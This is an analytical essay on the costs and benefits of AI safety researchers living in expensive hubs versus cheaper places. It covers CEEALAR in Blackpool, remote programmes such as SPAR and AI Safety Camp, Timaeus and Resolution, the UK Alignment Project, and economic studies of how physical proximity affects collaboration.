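The last column may be too low, because CEEALAR's *Applications Open* gives the usual number of subsidised residents as 12 to 20. With 15 residents, the stated budget comes to £18,000 each. CEEALAR has also underestimated its costs. In late 2023 it told donors that each resident cost £625 a month, but its spending in the year to that October works out at about £820.

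Even so, a year's room, meals and desk in Blackpool cost about as much as a year's desk and meals did at the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley. Low wages help keep CEEALAR's costs down. It once advertised for an operations manager at £31,286 to £35,457, about half or less of what FAR Labs offered its office manager. Colbourn also ran CEEALAR unpaid until 2025, when it hired a full-time director, Attila Ujvari, so some of the increase in the budget pays for work that Colbourn used to do.

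### Three claims about results

CEEALAR says it costs roughly half as much as London or San Francisco, but doesn't show the calculation. A rough check is to add the price of a room in a shared flat to the price of a desk with meals. Half the rent on a two-bedroom flat in Oakland is $15,600 a year, and a place at the Lightcone Offices cost about $18,000. CEEALAR's $17,750 is 53% of that total, or 35% with San Francisco rents. If the larger budget is correct, the shares rise to about 71% and 47%, so "half" is a fair description.

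A year at CEEALAR costs about as much as two months of the stipend at Astra, Constellation's fellowship, chiefly because CEEALAR doesn't pay most of its residents a stipend. Funders could also save on stipends in Berkeley if they found people who could live there without an income.

CEEALAR also reports that residents were 106% more productive than they would have been otherwise ("vs. the counterfactual"), but it has not explained how it measured this. The figure probably comes from the survey that every guest must complete before leaving. The introduction to CEEALAR's *End of Stay Report* tells guests that their answers provide the evidence CEEALAR needs "to secure continued support". If the survey is the source, people who had just had weeks of free or cheap lodging were estimating how much less they would have achieved elsewhere, knowing that a high number would help their hosts.

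The estimate may still be honest. If free lodging let someone quit a part-time job and go from 20 hours of research a week to 40, their output would double even if Blackpool did nothing for their concentration. A grant to stay at home could have had the same effect. But one former resident, Camille Berger, credited the place itself, saying that a silent workspace and motivated colleagues made a month there the most focused in a long time.

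The third claim concerns ML4Good, which runs intensive AI safety bootcamps. Asked for a success story, CEEALAR first replied that ML4Good's founders had met there and that the organisation "was conceived, founded and incubated" with its support. It later revised the reply to say that the organisers of ML4Good UK met at CEEALAR, and that one of them went on to co-found ML4Good as an organisation. The revised reply fits what CEEALAR wrote in 2023, when two guests who had previously worked in banking and tech had won funding to launch the British branch of a project already running in other countries. So CEEALAR helped two newcomers start something useful, but it did not originate the bootcamps.

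The broadest estimate of CEEALAR's results comes from its operations manager, who answered a prospective donor's questions about past guests in Colbourn's *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*. Of about 200 guests whose careers CEEALAR knew something about, at least half were still working on effective altruist causes, and the manager guessed that a third of those could not have done so without CEEALAR. That makes about 33 people. CEEALAR spent £540,000 in the three financial years to October 2023, or about £16,000 for each of them, though the true cost is higher because the hotel had been open for two years before that.

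On the earlier assumptions about Astra, each additional researcher from that fellowship would cost at least $210,000. The difference is too large to dismiss, but both figures rely on guesses about what people would otherwise have done. CEEALAR also counted anyone working on an effective altruist cause, and considered only about ten of the 200 to be in high-impact jobs, such as engineering at DeepMind. The manager apologised for the lack of data. Two years later, CEEALAR was still planning a system to track alumni for 24 months after they leave.

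### Why a cheap place ran short of money

In November 2025 CEEALAR had about four months of funding left. It had been in the same position two years earlier, when small donations from alumni and supporters kept it open. It had little more than a month of funding left when the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made an emergency grant. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which had previously turned it down, then paid for another year, and by July 2024 CEEALAR had about a year and a half of funding.

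Residents' payments can't replace these grants. If all 20 residents paid the maximum of £900 a month, they would cover 80% of the stated budget, but CEEALAR would then exclude the people it exists to help. It also takes paying guests, at £30 a night or more. A year at £30 a night comes to £10,950, less than the average cost of a place, so these guests help only by filling rooms that would otherwise be empty.

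CEEALAR's grants are harder to win because it looks for people whom funders overlook for lack of a track record, and then has to persuade the same funders that these people were worth supporting. Its staff admitted in a discussion of the 2025 appeal that subsidising housing for "self-directed people" is vague and hard to evaluate. They planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people partly because a funder would find it easier to judge. Some supporters objected that there were already plenty of fellowships and few places where a person could work for months without having to impress funders. But a commenter from MATS offered resources and accreditation to anyone who wanted to start a version of MATS in Blackpool.

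CEEALAR's distance from donors probably hurts it too, since grantmakers in Berkeley can visit Constellation much more easily. Austin Chen of Manifund and Mox gave money and praised the idea, but complained that Blackpool was too far for people in the Bay Area to visit.

The building still has its original 19th-century roof, which was at risk of collapse. Repairing it would cost nearly a quarter of what Colbourn paid for the hotel.

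The 2025 appeal seems to have raised little through the channels that left a public record. CEEALAR had asked supporters to vote for it in the Effective Altruism Forum's donation election, but *Donation Election 2025 winners* names two animal charities and a malaria charity, none of which received more than $6,700. CEEALAR's Manifund page showed $3,226 raised of a $150,000 goal. In the thread *Where did you donate this year?* (2025), one person listed CEEALAR as their largest donation, but most of that money went on a retreat they were running there.

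CEEALAR nevertheless lasted longer than the four months. *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* announced that the volunteers behind AISafety.com, a directory of AI safety resources, had chosen it for a four-day gathering in September 2026, with free rooms and meals. It is unclear who filled the funding gap or whether the roof has been repaired.

### Living cheaply without a hotel

Researchers can find cheap housing without a charity's help. matthes (2026), in *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, describes buying a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield, a large city in northern England, for £70,000 ($92,000). The flat is within walking distance of the central station, about two hours from London by train. At the median rent, a one-bedroom in San Francisco would cost the same amount in 23 months.

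matthes likes London about 50% more than Sheffield, but puts housing there at three to six times the price. The argument is mostly about what people can do with the difference. Those with savings can start an organisation that might fail, spend longer looking for the right job, or take time off to learn. Three years of the rent difference between Berkeley and Pittsburgh come to between $33,000 and $54,000. A commenter who moves around South-East Asia and the Balkans lives on $2,000 to $3,000 a month, and at that rate the money would last between 11 and 27 months.

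Another commenter moved to Paraguay, saved 80% to 90% of their consulting income and used the profits to start Sentinel, a forecasting group, before any funder supported it. But they think they might have achieved more in the United States if living there had helped them raise money and work with donors.

matthes also thinks people overestimate what they get from a hub, especially after the first one to three months. Many of matthes's friends in hubs work from home most days, go to two events a month or fewer, and barely speak to anyone when they do use a shared office. matthes suspects that groupthink is worse in the biggest hubs, too, as some researchers have said of Berkeley.

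If the first three months do bring most of the benefit, a visit to Berkeley is much better value than moving there permanently. Three months there cost an extra $2,750 to $4,500 in rent, a quarter of the yearly difference, plus flights and the rent on any home left empty. After that, a researcher could come back to attend conferences, raise money or change jobs.

The estimate of one to three months comes from matthes's own experience and from watching friends. That experience is a poor guide to what a short stay is worth, because matthes had lived in Oxford for several years. Someone who leaves after three months may keep weaker contacts than someone who stayed for years.

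### What people lose by leaving

A man who spent six months in Oxford and four years in London before returning to Melbourne suspects his impact has fallen a great deal, even though he goes to conferences once or twice a year. In London he once had to interview people at six organisations that advise donors, and he had a good friend at each. He agrees with matthes that the benefit of staying longer eventually drops, but thinks this happens after 6 to 12 months. Friends made in that time trust each other enough to work together remotely, but their casual conversations mostly stop when one of them leaves. His meetings with American colleagues also now start at seven in the morning.

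From Sheffield, matthes can attend an evening talk in London and keeps the same office hours as people there. The Melbourne example is therefore better evidence against moving to another continent than against moving two hours away by train.

Other readers thought matthes should have focused on income rather than expenses. One pointed out that a frugal person can at most cut their expenses to zero, while someone who moves to the centre of their field might multiply their earnings or impact by ten. The tenfold figure was only an illustration, but high salaries do outweigh rent for some people. METR's lowest salary for a research job in Berkeley leaves about $52,000 a year more after tax than a $200,000 job elsewhere, which is roughly three or more times the extra rent. An independent researcher on a fixed grant wouldn't earn more by moving. Remote workers can sometimes combine a high salary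 with low rent. *Should you move to a high cost of living city* mentions an engineer who earned a Silicon Valley salary in Montana, but another commenter on that piece had the impression that remote programmers usually earn much less.

Employers can distort the choice of where to live by adjusting pay for location. If a nonprofit pays 20% more in an expensive city, a junior employee on $60,000 gains $12,000 by living there and a senior one on $200,000 gains $40,000, though a given flat costs them both the same. matthes observes that such adjustments can push senior staff towards the most expensive places. A former startup manager replied that an employer who believes in working together in person should pay more to those who come in.

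The premium can also be smaller than the difference in median rents. One person spending a few months in San Francisco estimated that it cost only about $1,100 a month more than a cheaper place in Europe, and more than half of that was for a shared office. The $1,100 was less than half the difference in median one-bedroom rent between San Francisco and Pittsburgh. They had a very cheap room in a shared flat and lived on beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office. They found the office very good for productivity, but weren't confident that the gain was worth $1,100 a month.

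### Who should live where

Few people want to live very frugally for ten years, and hardly anyone can do it with children. The visitor thought the case against hubs was strongest for people who want a family or a settled home. A couple with a child in a two-bedroom flat would pay about $46,700 a year more in San Francisco than in Pittsburgh, which is three and a half times the visitor's extra costs.

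Beginners have the most to gain from a hub, as matthes accepts, but they have the least money. The best arrangement for them is a few months in a hub, paid for by a fellowship such as MATS. CEEALAR suits those who can't get a fellowship yet, or who need time to find out whether they like the work. They will have peers there all day, but fewer experienced researchers than at Constellation or LISA.

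For established researchers, the type of work matters more. A theorist with a long project and a few collaborators can do most of the work in Sheffield, as can a programmer whose team is already remote. An adviser to ministers needs to be in the capital. The best place for founders is less clear, since living cheaply gives them longer to test an odd idea, but they may eventually need to be near investors or grantmakers. matthes also makes an exception for some people in AI safety who benefit greatly from hearing local news a little sooner. This benefit is most plausible for people who study the newest models or decide which projects to fund.

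The best place to live can change with age. In his thirties, the man who returned to Melbourne found that he wanted to be near his parents, so that they could help with children and he could help them when they needed it. Each year in London had strengthened his friendships there and weakened those at home. He advises people to decide early, because moving home is far easier at 28 and single than at 42 with a spouse and two children.

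## Remote programmes, smaller hubs and grants spread across countries

A researcher who stays in Sheffield or Melbourne still needs colleagues and an income. Online programmes provide colleagues for a few months at a time, and some organisations employ people in several countries. The British government has also paid researchers to study AI safety at the universities where they already worked.

### Learning research online

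AI Safety Camp and SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, both put beginners into small teams that work online with someone more experienced. According to *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), each team at the camp spends some weeks on a project and then writes up its findings. The camp's ninth edition began in early 2024 with 130 people on 26 projects, on subjects ranging from the inner workings of models to copyright litigation.

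At SPAR, mentors propose projects and beginners apply to join them. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, each lasting three months. Past mentors have come from Redwood, METR and Google DeepMind, among others.

Part-time work lets people try research without giving up a job or a degree, but they do less of it. SPAR mentees choose to work between 5 and 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks, compared with about 480 hours in 12 full-time weeks at MATS. SPAR mentors give between 2 and 10 hours a week. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, says a typical round has more than 400 mentees and 130 mentors, so a mentor who gives the minimum has about 40 minutes a week for each mentee. MATS guarantees only slightly more mentoring, but its fellows also spend all day together.

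#### What a new researcher costs

Both programmes are cheap because they don't have to house or feed anyone. SPAR described itself on an older website as a volunteer programme, so most mentees presumably lived on a salary, savings or a student grant.

AI Safety Camp commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, which traced the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps and judged whether those who had moved further into safety research would have done so anyway. The camp's organisers reported a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The rough estimate for CEEALAR is in the same range, while the one for Astra is at least seven times as high.

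Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the organisers could comment on the draft. But Arb looked up what participants did afterwards, which is better evidence than asking them how much the camp had helped. A bigger problem is that the estimate counts every new researcher equally, though a few will probably do most of the valuable work.

Unpaid labour also kept costs down. AI Safety Camp says its organisers had no income from running the ninth camp, and during it they warned that it might be the last. Five donors had offered a total of $7,000 through Manifund. With another $21,000, the organisers thought they might manage a minimal camp the next year, helping project leaders for two and a half months and leaving the rest to them. By Arb's estimate, that $28,000 was the cost of one or two new researchers. The organisers eventually raised just enough for a reduced tenth camp. Funders should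 have been eager to pay if they believed the estimate, so they probably doubted either the number of researchers or their quality.

Kairos (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had granted it $50 million over two years for SPAR and its other programmes. SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. SPAR will therefore reject about nine in ten applicants, even though it has plenty of money and doesn't need office space for participants.

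Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core safety organisations after taking part in one of its programmes. It found them with an AI agent, checked each one by hand, and considers the count conservative. Even if all 80 came through SPAR, they would equal only a fifth of the people in a single round, and SPAR has run several. MATS reports a far larger share for its alumni, but SPAR takes people at an earlier stage, and some may take such jobs later.

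Kairos gives neither a cost per mentee nor the share who finish, and the second omission is significant because people can very easily drop out of an online programme. Its size gives a rough idea of the cost. In January 2026 Kairos had only three staff. At a guessed $200,000 a year each, a year and a half of their work cost $900,000, and Kairos had also provided more than $1.4 million for university groups. Together that comes to about $29,000 for each of the 80 people, near the top of AI Safety Camp's range. The figure leaves out SPAR's computing and other bills, and it credits Kairos with people who would have found such jobs without it.

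Despite SPAR's growth, Kairos has become keener on meeting in person. After taking over a series of short workshops, it concluded that they were the best way it knew to get people who had already encountered AI safety to switch to working on it full time. It planned six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each.

In reply to AI Safety Camp's appeal, a participant in the 2021–22 camp called the programme "incredibly cheap" but said it had affected them less than MATS. They found this unsurprising because MATS is full time and in person. The comparison can't show which of those differences mattered more.

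### Timaeus, from four cities to Berkeley

Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. By July 2024 its staff were working remotely from Melbourne, the Bay Area, London and Amsterdam, and for 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million.

Most staff at Timaeus had only two or three hours of scheduled meetings a week, and everyone met in person at two retreats a year, according to its *Research Scientist*. Longer meetings would have been hard to arrange across time zones. People who work nine to five in Melbourne and Berkeley share three working hours on four days a week in December, and only one hour on those days in July. People in London share none with either city unless somebody starts early or stays late.

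Retreats are a substitute for an office and are probably cheaper. If each costs $3,000 a person in flights and lodging, which is a guess, Timaeus spent $6,000 a year per employee on two retreats, a third of what a place at the Lightcone Offices cost.

#### Pay at a distance

In early 2025, Timaeus offered researchers and engineers $70,000 to $140,000 a year, depending on experience and location. A year later, according to its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles*, it was hiring contractors at $50 to $100 an hour, based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000 plus about 30% to make up for the lack of health insurance and paid leave. Even $160,000 is far below METR's lowest salary for a research job in Berkeley. The jobs may not be equivalent, but the gap is much too large to be explained by rent.

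Kairos is also remote-first, though its "center of gravity" is in the Bay Area and its staff meet for three retreats a year. By its published figures, senior staff get a base salary of up to $195,000, or up to $270,000 if they live in the Bay Area. For generalist posts, the limits are $145,000 and $200,000.

At the top of each range, a senior employee earns $75,000 more for living in the Bay Area, and a generalist earns $55,000 more. The generalist's increase is about what it takes to offset San Francisco's rents, and both increases are well above what Berkeley's rents would justify. Both are about 38%, so senior staff gain the most in dollars, which is the pattern matthes complained about.

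#### The move to one building

Timaeus had expected to settle in Berkeley or London within months of its early 2025 hiring round. In January 2026 it was still remote, with hubs in Berkeley, London and Melbourne. Later that year, its leaders joined Geoffrey Irving and other members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a nonprofit for which Irving was moving to the Bay Area. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It will have a large office in Berkeley, with other researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

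The founders argue that science moves fastest when very talented people are "in the same building, talking regularly", because partial success in one line of research can fill a gap in another. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) might identify that behaviour, but it depends on knowing what a model is likely to learn. If separate organisations share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will exchange ideas six times before it arrives.

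That is a good argument for talking often, but a weekly video call would provide about 150 exchanges in the same period. The argument supports a single organisation more strongly than a single building. The founders' main example is the work that Timaeus and the institute's team did together while they belonged to separate organisations and presumably met mostly online. The founders say more time together will help, and they may be right, but the collaboration evidently survived the distance. Irving himself moved for family reasons.

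Resolution is in a hurry and has little reason to save on rent, because the extra cost is small relative to its funding. It has a grant of $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Paying 80 people an extra $30,000 each to cover Berkeley rents would cost $2.4 million a year, or 1.5% of the grant. Resolution also expects to pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally do and to spend heavily on computing.

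### Melbourne and Berlin

Melbourne became a small hub because some of the mathematicians who understood singular learning theory were already there. Timaeus produced its early papers with a group at the University of Melbourne and several independent researchers. Edmund Lau, a doctoral student at the university, was the first author of a paper on the learning coefficient. Timaeus later used this measure to track how networks develop during training.

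Timaeus (2023) also planned a hackathon in Melbourne, alongside events in Berkeley, Amsterdam and Oxford, and hoped to pilot a university course on mathematical methods in AI safety. Unlike a remote job, the university offers students and a seminar. Singular learning theory takes a long time to learn, and beginners at the university can study it among people who already know it. The university may also attract mathematicians who had never thought about AI safety and would not have applied to a fellowship in California.

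These benefits are narrow. A group of mathematicians would have been little help to the man who missed his London contacts after moving back to Melbourne. A hub built around one subject also depends on a few people. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, is now one of the founders of Resolution. That organisation is centred on Berkeley, and its Melbourne staff will work remotely.

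The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports several areas of science and technology, runs the Berlin hub. It offers grants, office space and computing at two sites, in Berlin and San Francisco, according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. Applicants can ask for one of these or all three, but Foresight gives priority to people who will be active members in person. It set up the sites partly because it worries that computing, talent and decisions about AI are becoming too concentrated.

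A remote worker in Berlin would have to find a desk and colleagues separately, and perhaps pay for the desk. But Foresight's members work on AI for science as well as AI safety, so a safety researcher there may have few neighbours in the same field.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute has funded researchers without asking them to join a hub. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 other funders had joined, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, and the total had reached £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the first 60 projects to receive grants, which are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

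If all the money went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries had sent more than 800 applications, so applicants in about 34 countries got nothing. Funding projects in eight countries still spreads the work more widely than a shared office does, although some of the money went to the Bay Area. One grant supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of training more predictable.

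Another went to Dirk Bergemann, an economist at Yale, and Stephen Morris, an economist at MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. Neither is likely to give up a professorship to work at Constellation. They already have salaries, offices and students, so a grant can add AI safety to their research without paying for a new institution. This kind of funding can also reach people who haven't already decided to work on AI safety, as most people at hubs have.

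#### Terms for researchers elsewhere

Researchers could live in any country, subject to financial checks, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant, so most doctoral students could not be lead applicants. The institute was willing to pair independent researchers with a host that could receive the money for them. Budgets could include a share of office rent.

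Shortlisted applicants spent three or four weeks improving their plans with a researcher from the institute, and a separate panel then assessed them. Of the 101 on the shortlist, 60 received grants. The same researcher could keep advising a project after it started, typically in monthly calls, with optional visits. That much contact is sensible for a professor with a clear plan, but a beginner would need far more.

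Some of the terms suit universities better than small nonprofits. The institute pays monthly in arrears, with an advance only in exceptional cases. A university can easily wait for the money, but an organisation with four months of funding might struggle. The scheme lets researchers work where they live, but the agreement ends if they move to another university, which gives them a reason to stay where they are.

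It is too early to judge the research, because the recommended length for most projects was 6 to 24 months and many will still be running. The institute had promised another round in summer 2026, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants. By then, Irving and others from the team that ran the first round had announced Resolution, which has a single grant about four and a half times the size of the whole Alignment Project and plans to pass a small part of it on to researchers elsewhere.

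### What remains hard at a distance

Computing is the easiest resource to provide remotely. Alignment Project researchers could ask for cloud computing from Amazon (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its own platform for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

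But companies now keep some of their newest models private for long periods. Resolution's founders expect companies to share these models only with organisations that have invested heavily in security, and expect that in some cases the decision won't be the company's alone. One large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects, while 60 teams at separate universities would each have to pay for their own. This favours large organisations but not necessarily expensive cities, since a secure office could just as well be in Pittsburgh.

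Employers also find it harder to trust people they have never met. In Berkeley, a mentor can recommend a promising fellow over lunch. Kairos found that many training programmes have no good way to pass on the names of promising participants. It is testing a database called Talent Commons, where organisations share information about participants and job applicants who consent. People can see everything in their own profile and withdraw at any time. If employers come to rely on it, a good SPAR mentee in Lagos could get some of the advantage of having worked at Constellation. But mentors may be less frank in a profile the mentee can read than they would be in conversation with an employer.

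Beginners outside the hubs have fewer options than experienced researchers. The Alignment Project did not pay for training, and Resolution does not plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders worry that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for people who need that support. SPAR accepts beginners, and Kairos wants to hire research managers to support its less experienced mentors.

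Participants in online programmes may still have to keep Californian hours. SPAR (2025) scheduled its Demo Day, where teams present their projects, for 10 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. Pacific time, which was 10:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. in India.

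## What studies find about working near colleagues

Most people on both sides of the debate about hubs argue from their own experience. Economists have better evidence, though it concerns other kinds of workers. Simply comparing cities proves little, because ambitious people move to expensive cities and would probably have done well elsewhere. The most useful studies look at events that brought people together or separated them regardless of their own choices, such as the collapse of a large employer, a ban on asbestos and the pandemic.

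"Being near colleagues" can mean sharing a team room, working in the same building, living in the same city or meeting occasionally. Members of Constellation who belong to different organisations share a building. A researcher who works from home in Berkeley lives in the same city as hundreds of others but may see none of them on a normal day. When Timaeus's staff were remote, they met at two retreats a year. People can fly to a retreat from almost anywhere, and a team can share a room in Pittsburgh as easily as in Berkeley, so evidence that a team room helps is not by itself a reason to pay the location premium.

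### The same city

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) tracked 109,846 American inventors through their patents. Inventors are even more geographically concentrated than safety researchers. The ten largest clusters hold 69% of the country's computer science inventors and 77% of its semiconductor inventors. When inventors moved to a city with a large cluster in their field, the number and quality of their patents rose.

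Inventors are modestly more productive in larger clusters. In a 2019 working version of the paper, Moretti estimated that an inventor produces roughly 5% more patents when the local cluster doubles in size. On that estimate, an inventor who moves to a cluster ten times as large would produce about 16% more.

Moretti compared the same inventors before and after they moved, so the estimate does not simply reflect better inventors living in bigger clusters. But people often move because they have found a better job, and the job could account for some of the extra patents. Kodak's decline let Moretti test the effect on inventors who had not moved. Kodak dominated the high-tech industry in Rochester, New York, until digital cameras ruined its business, and the city's cluster shrank by about half between 1996 and 2007. Moretti found that the output of Rochester inventors who worked for other firms,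 in fields other than photography, fell by about a fifth compared with that of inventors in other cities.

That is much more than the 4% or 5% loss that the general estimate implies for halving a cluster. Rochester probably suffered in other ways when its main employer collapsed. For example, suppliers and investors may have left too. The Kodak test therefore supports the claim that losing neighbours does harm, but the smaller figure is a safer guide to how much.

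Even the smaller figure is for successful inventors and measures patents, which safety researchers rarely file. It is also unclear whether a safety researcher's cluster should include only other safety researchers or computer scientists more generally. Pittsburgh, for example, has few AI safety researchers but many computer scientists, because of Carnegie Mellon University. If computer scientists are nearly as useful to work near as safety researchers, moving from Pittsburgh to Berkeley increases the size of a researcher's cluster much less than a count of safety researchers suggests.

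### Teams spread over several cities

A hub might also help people do more original work, which a count of patents could miss. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu compared teams in one city with teams spread across two or more, using 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020.

The researchers measured each paper's originality with a score based on later citations. They counted the later papers that cite it but none of its sources, subtracted those that cite both it and at least one of its sources, and divided the result by the number of later papers that cite the paper or any of its sources. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper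 on the human genome, which built on much earlier work, scores −0.017.

Lin and colleagues call work with a score above zero disruptive. Teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart produced less of it:

| Chance that the work is disruptive | Team in one city | Distant team |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 28% | 22% |
| Papers, after adjustment | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents | 67% | 55% |
| Patents, after adjustment | 58.2% | 56.5% |

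Adjusting for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors removes most of the gap, leaving distant teams only 3% or 4% less likely to produce disruptive work. The true effect of distance might be smaller or larger, since the adjustment cannot cover every difference between the teams. Distant teams' papers received more citations on average, so a funder who cares about citations would not conclude that distance does harm.

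The study's evidence on who does what within a team is more worrying for remote beginners. It draws on 89,575 papers from four journals in which the authors stated what each of them had contributed. The same scientists helped to conceive the research in 63% of cases when their team was in one city and 51% when it was spread across cities. In distant teams, two equally cited authors had a 33% chance of both helping to conceive the work, but the chance dropped to 23% if one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In one-city teams it stayed at about 34% however unequal the authors were. Junior members of distant teams thus seem to do more of the experiments and data work, while senior members do more of the thinking about what to study.

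Lin and colleagues left out conference papers because citation habits differ between kinds of publication. This limit matters especially for AI, since machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Safety research also doesn't always need disruptive papers. Checking whether an AI company's risk report is sound is valuable, but it builds on somebody else's document and might score close to zero on disruption.

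#### Whether distance still matters

The disadvantage may already have disappeared. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, used the same kind of score on more than ten million teams that published between 1961 and 2020, and counted roughly the top tenth of papers as disruptive. They could follow some teams whose members all belonged to one institution at first but later did not. After such a split, a team was 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive research in a given year, from a base of about 10%. By the fourth year, the drop was more than two points.

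When Chen and colleagues divided the data by period, however, they found that distance did harm only up to 2010. They found no clear effect for the 2010s as a whole, and after 2015 dispersed teams did slightly better. VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, a summary of the study for general readers, attributes the reversal to better remote-work technology. The timing fits, since Zoom, Slack and Google Drive all appeared between 2012 and 2013. Teams in countries with more broadband connections also lost less by working apart, though this result is statistically weak.

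Frey co-wrote both studies, but their findings for recent years conflict, because Lin and colleagues found the disadvantage in every period. Chen and colleagues define distance by institution and Lin and colleagues by city, so a team split between University College London and Imperial College counts as distant only under Chen and colleagues' definition. The cut-off for "disruptive" is also much higher in *Disrupting Science*. Neither difference obviously explains why the effect should reverse, and recent papers have had little time to collect the citations that the score depends on. Splitting a team between cities seems to have made original work slightly less likely in the past, but nobody can be confident that it still does.

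### The same building

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studies a nearly random reshuffling of scientists caused by France's ban on asbestos. From 1997, an outside agency cleared asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris, moving laboratories in five waves over 17 years. It often gave them short notice and little say in where they went. As a result, 383 pairs of laboratories that had been in different buildings ended up in the same building.

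Those pairs became 3.5 times more likely to publish together. The increase was about 1.5 percentage points a year, compared with a yearly chance of 0.4% for the average pair on the campus. Most neighbours still published nothing together in a given year. But the campus is small, with laboratories an average of 170 metres apart, so these people could already have walked to one another in a few minutes.

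In Paris, joint papers began to appear only two years or more after a move. Some of that delay is the time it takes to do an experiment and publish it in a journal, which would be shorter in AI safety, where people often post results as soon as they have them. Even so, if the Paris finding applies, few of Constellation's visiting fellows, who stay for three to six months, would meet a collaborator and finish a paper before leaving.

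The benefit of sharing a building also lasted after people moved apart. Catalini found no clear drop in collaboration among the 248 pairs of laboratories that the moves separated, which suggests that the building had mainly helped people discover each other. This is good evidence for spending time in a hub and then leaving. But the laboratories gradually diverged in what they read and cited, and there are signs that collaboration fell among pairs with very similar interests.

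Pairs of laboratories that worked on different topics gained the most from sharing a building. Those with similar interests gained little, presumably because they already read the same journals and met at the same conferences. When neighbours worked together, their papers were 1.36 times more likely to rank in the top quarter by citations. There were probably more weak papers too, because people will try a less promising idea with someone nearby.

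During the moves, laboratories did a larger share of their work with others in the same building, but their share with laboratories elsewhere on the campus fell by more than twice as much, so new neighbours partly replaced old collaborators. This part of the study is only descriptive, and the disruption of moving may explain the drop. Still, it suggests a problem with how shared offices describe their results, because a count of the projects that began at Constellation's lunch tables leaves out those its members would otherwise have started with somebody else.

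### The same team room

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, a working paper by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023, revised June 2026), studies software engineers at a large American online retailer. Before an engineer's code can go live, colleagues have to review it and comment on it. The reviewer has usually been at the firm longer than the engineer who wrote the code, so the comments serve as training as well as a check.

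Before the pandemic, about half of the engineers at headquarters were on teams that sat in one building, and another third were on teams split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. While the offices were open, engineers whose teams sat together received 1.92 more comments on each piece of code than those on split teams. When everyone began working from home in 2020, the gap narrowed by 1.47 comments. The study treats this change as the effect of proximity, which amounts to 18.3% more feedback. According to a program that graded the comments, a disproportionate share of the lost ones were useful.

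Engineers on teams split by a ten-minute walk got as little feedback as those with teammates several states away. The firm's daily team meetings lasted only ten to fifteen minutes, so nobody wanted to walk ten minutes each way. If one member could not be there in person, everybody usually joined by video from their desks. When a team that had sat together hired somebody elsewhere, feedback fell sharply even among the original members, who still sat side by side.

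New and young engineers gained most from sitting near their team. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues, presumably because they spent more time helping them. The difference in output between experienced engineers who sat near their colleagues and those who didn't disappeared when the offices closed and returned when they reopened. The firm adapted by hiring older workers while its offices were closed, then went back to hiring younger ones.

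A second set of data, from the firm's return to the office, suggests that feedback improves the work. After the firm asked staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teams sat together became 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that were soon deleted, compared with engineers on scattered teams. Such files turn up in about 15% of changes to the code, so this is a reduction of around a seventh. The engineers on teams that sat together also became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs. Less experienced people gained about twice as much as the average. Some of the training lasted, since those who had spent longer on teams that sat together kept writing better code after everyone was remote.

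Engineers got these gains without coming in every day. They averaged 1.9 days a week, although they were asked to come in for three, and mostly chose Tuesdays to Thursdays. The gains seem to depend on teammates coming in on the same days.

Bloom, Han and Liang ran a six-month trial of hybrid work, reported in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024), with 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. They used dates of birth to decide who could work from home two days a week and who had to come in for all five. Employees in the hybrid group quit at a rate a third lower. Their performance reviews over the following two years were no worse, and the engineers among them wrote as much code.

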